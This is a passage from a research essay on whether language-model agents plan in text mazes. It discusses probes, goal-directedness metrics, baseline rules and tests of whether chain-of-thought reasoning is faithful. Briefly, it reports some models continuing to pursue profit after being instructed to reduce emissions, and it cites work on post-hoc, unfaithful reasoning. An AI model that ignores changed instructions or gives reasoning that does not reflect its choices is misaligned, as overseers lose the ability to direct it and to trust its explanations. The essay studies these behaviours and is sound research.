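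These distances form a value function, so the model seems to contain something like the field that spreading-field ascent needs, but it often fails to climb that field. When Luo and colleagues shifted the model's internal numbers in a direction they had linked to better moves, its success rate rose from 58 to 64 percent on 100 grids. The success rate of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 14 to 30 percent.

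A failed detour is therefore ambiguous for a language model, as it is for an animal facing a transparent barrier. Luo and colleagues used city-block distance as a comparison for their probes, but they didn't run an agent that followed it. Without that agent's score, it is hard to tell whether 54.6 percent beats greedy ascent.

### Goals that change

None of these experiments includes the unsensed-target test. Most of the prompts showed the goal's position at every step. In the partly hidden grids of Arghal and colleagues, the agent couldn't see the goal at first and wasn't told where it was, so even a planner could only search for it.

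The nearest available evidence comes from a simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), in which an agent pursued profit for 15 steps and then received an instruction to reduce emissions for the next 10. Models in the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Continuing to pursue profit resembles following a fixed route after the food has moved. But switching at once doesn't require planning, because a feedback rule that responds to the latest instruction would also switch.

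A language model may not need to carry its goal from one step to the next. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a model that wrote programs in several stages. In more than 90 percent of cases, they could identify the next stage from the model's internal activations three tokens (small pieces of text) before it began. They propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task, compares it with the work so far and pursues what remains. That resembles feedback from a remaining error, although each stage may still require planning.

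An experimenter could easily set up the unsensed-target test in a text grid by removing the goal's symbol and stating the goal's new location in a sentence. The earlier grid with a newly closed passage and two possible goal locations would work unchanged.

### Ability, effort and baselines

An agent may also do badly because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this with

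goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score).

Everitt and colleagues asked models to build towers from simulated blocks, and separately tested skills such as estimating a block's height. The models took fewer measurements when estimating height was only one part of a larger task, so they often chose the wrong blocks. A goal-directedness score of 1 means that the agent made full use of what it can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to that score.

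The same approach would help with mazes. A model could first name the walls around a square, count columns and say which of two marked routes is shorter. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to go around a block of lava in a text grid. In one failed run, it went down and across, but miscounted the columns and turned up too soon, into the lava. A score that recorded only the failure would not show that the agent had begun the right detour.

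But this measure doesn't show whether an agent plans. An agent that is capable only of greedy ascent, and always uses it, has a goal-directedness of 1. The measure also uses random movement as its baseline, which is low. Suppose a model reaches the goal in 60 percent of mazes, random movement reaches it in 10 percent, and the model's abilities would allow 85 percent. The model's goal-directedness is (60 − 10)/(85 − 10), or 0.67, even if greedy ascent also reaches the goal in 60 percent of mazes.

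Researchers who test language-model agents should therefore run simple rules on the same grids, with the same information and step limit. These should include greedy ascent, boundary following with either hand, and, when the prompt includes the agent's past positions, trail avoidance. Each rule takes a few lines of code and almost no compute compared with a language model.

### Written reasoning before the first move

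Suppose a model writes "Going up takes 11 steps and going down takes 19, so I'll go up" and then moves up. If that sentence determined the move, the model planned, because it compared the predicted results of two sequences of actions. Making the comparison in text still counts as planning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) therefore requires that the written steps matter causally and that the conclusion depend on them.

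A model may settle on its answer first and write the reasons afterward. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model wrote any reasoning, and that altering those activations could change the answer.

Experiments on mazes give another reason for doubt. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 30-by-30 mazes. Each training example included a record of an A* search, listing the squares it examined and their estimated distances, followed by the route. For some models, the researchers paired each maze with the search record from a different maze. These models did about as well as models trained on correct records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid search and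 then a correct route.

Training on either kind of record still worked better than training on routes alone. Extra text may give a network more computing steps regardless of its content, as standing still did for the Sokoban network. But the content may still matter somewhat, since *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed high when the records were all correct or all swapped but dipped when the training data mixed them. These small models learned to imitate search records from scratch, so they may use text differently from a large model that writes in ordinary language.

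The best evidence for taking a model's written reasoning seriously comes from experiments that alter it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) altered one step in a model's correct written solutions, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school arithmetic and 40.9 percent on harder reasoning problems. The model mostly ignored its written steps on easy problems and relied on them more on hard ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) similarly cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

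A model's written reasoning is better evidence of how it chose a move when it must take a long detour than when it is crossing an open room. An experimenter can first check whether the model needs to write out its reasoning by asking for the move immediately. If the model chooses equally well without writing anything, the text probably doesn't determine its choice.

A stronger test would edit the model's written comparison of two routes. Suppose going up takes 11 steps and going down takes 19. After the model writes both numbers, the experimenter changes the 11 to 21 and lets it continue. If the model then goes down, and changing an irrelevant number doesn't have the same effect, the written comparison helped determine the move. If it still goes up, it may have ignored the text or counted the steps again. A second count would often be visible in what it writes next.
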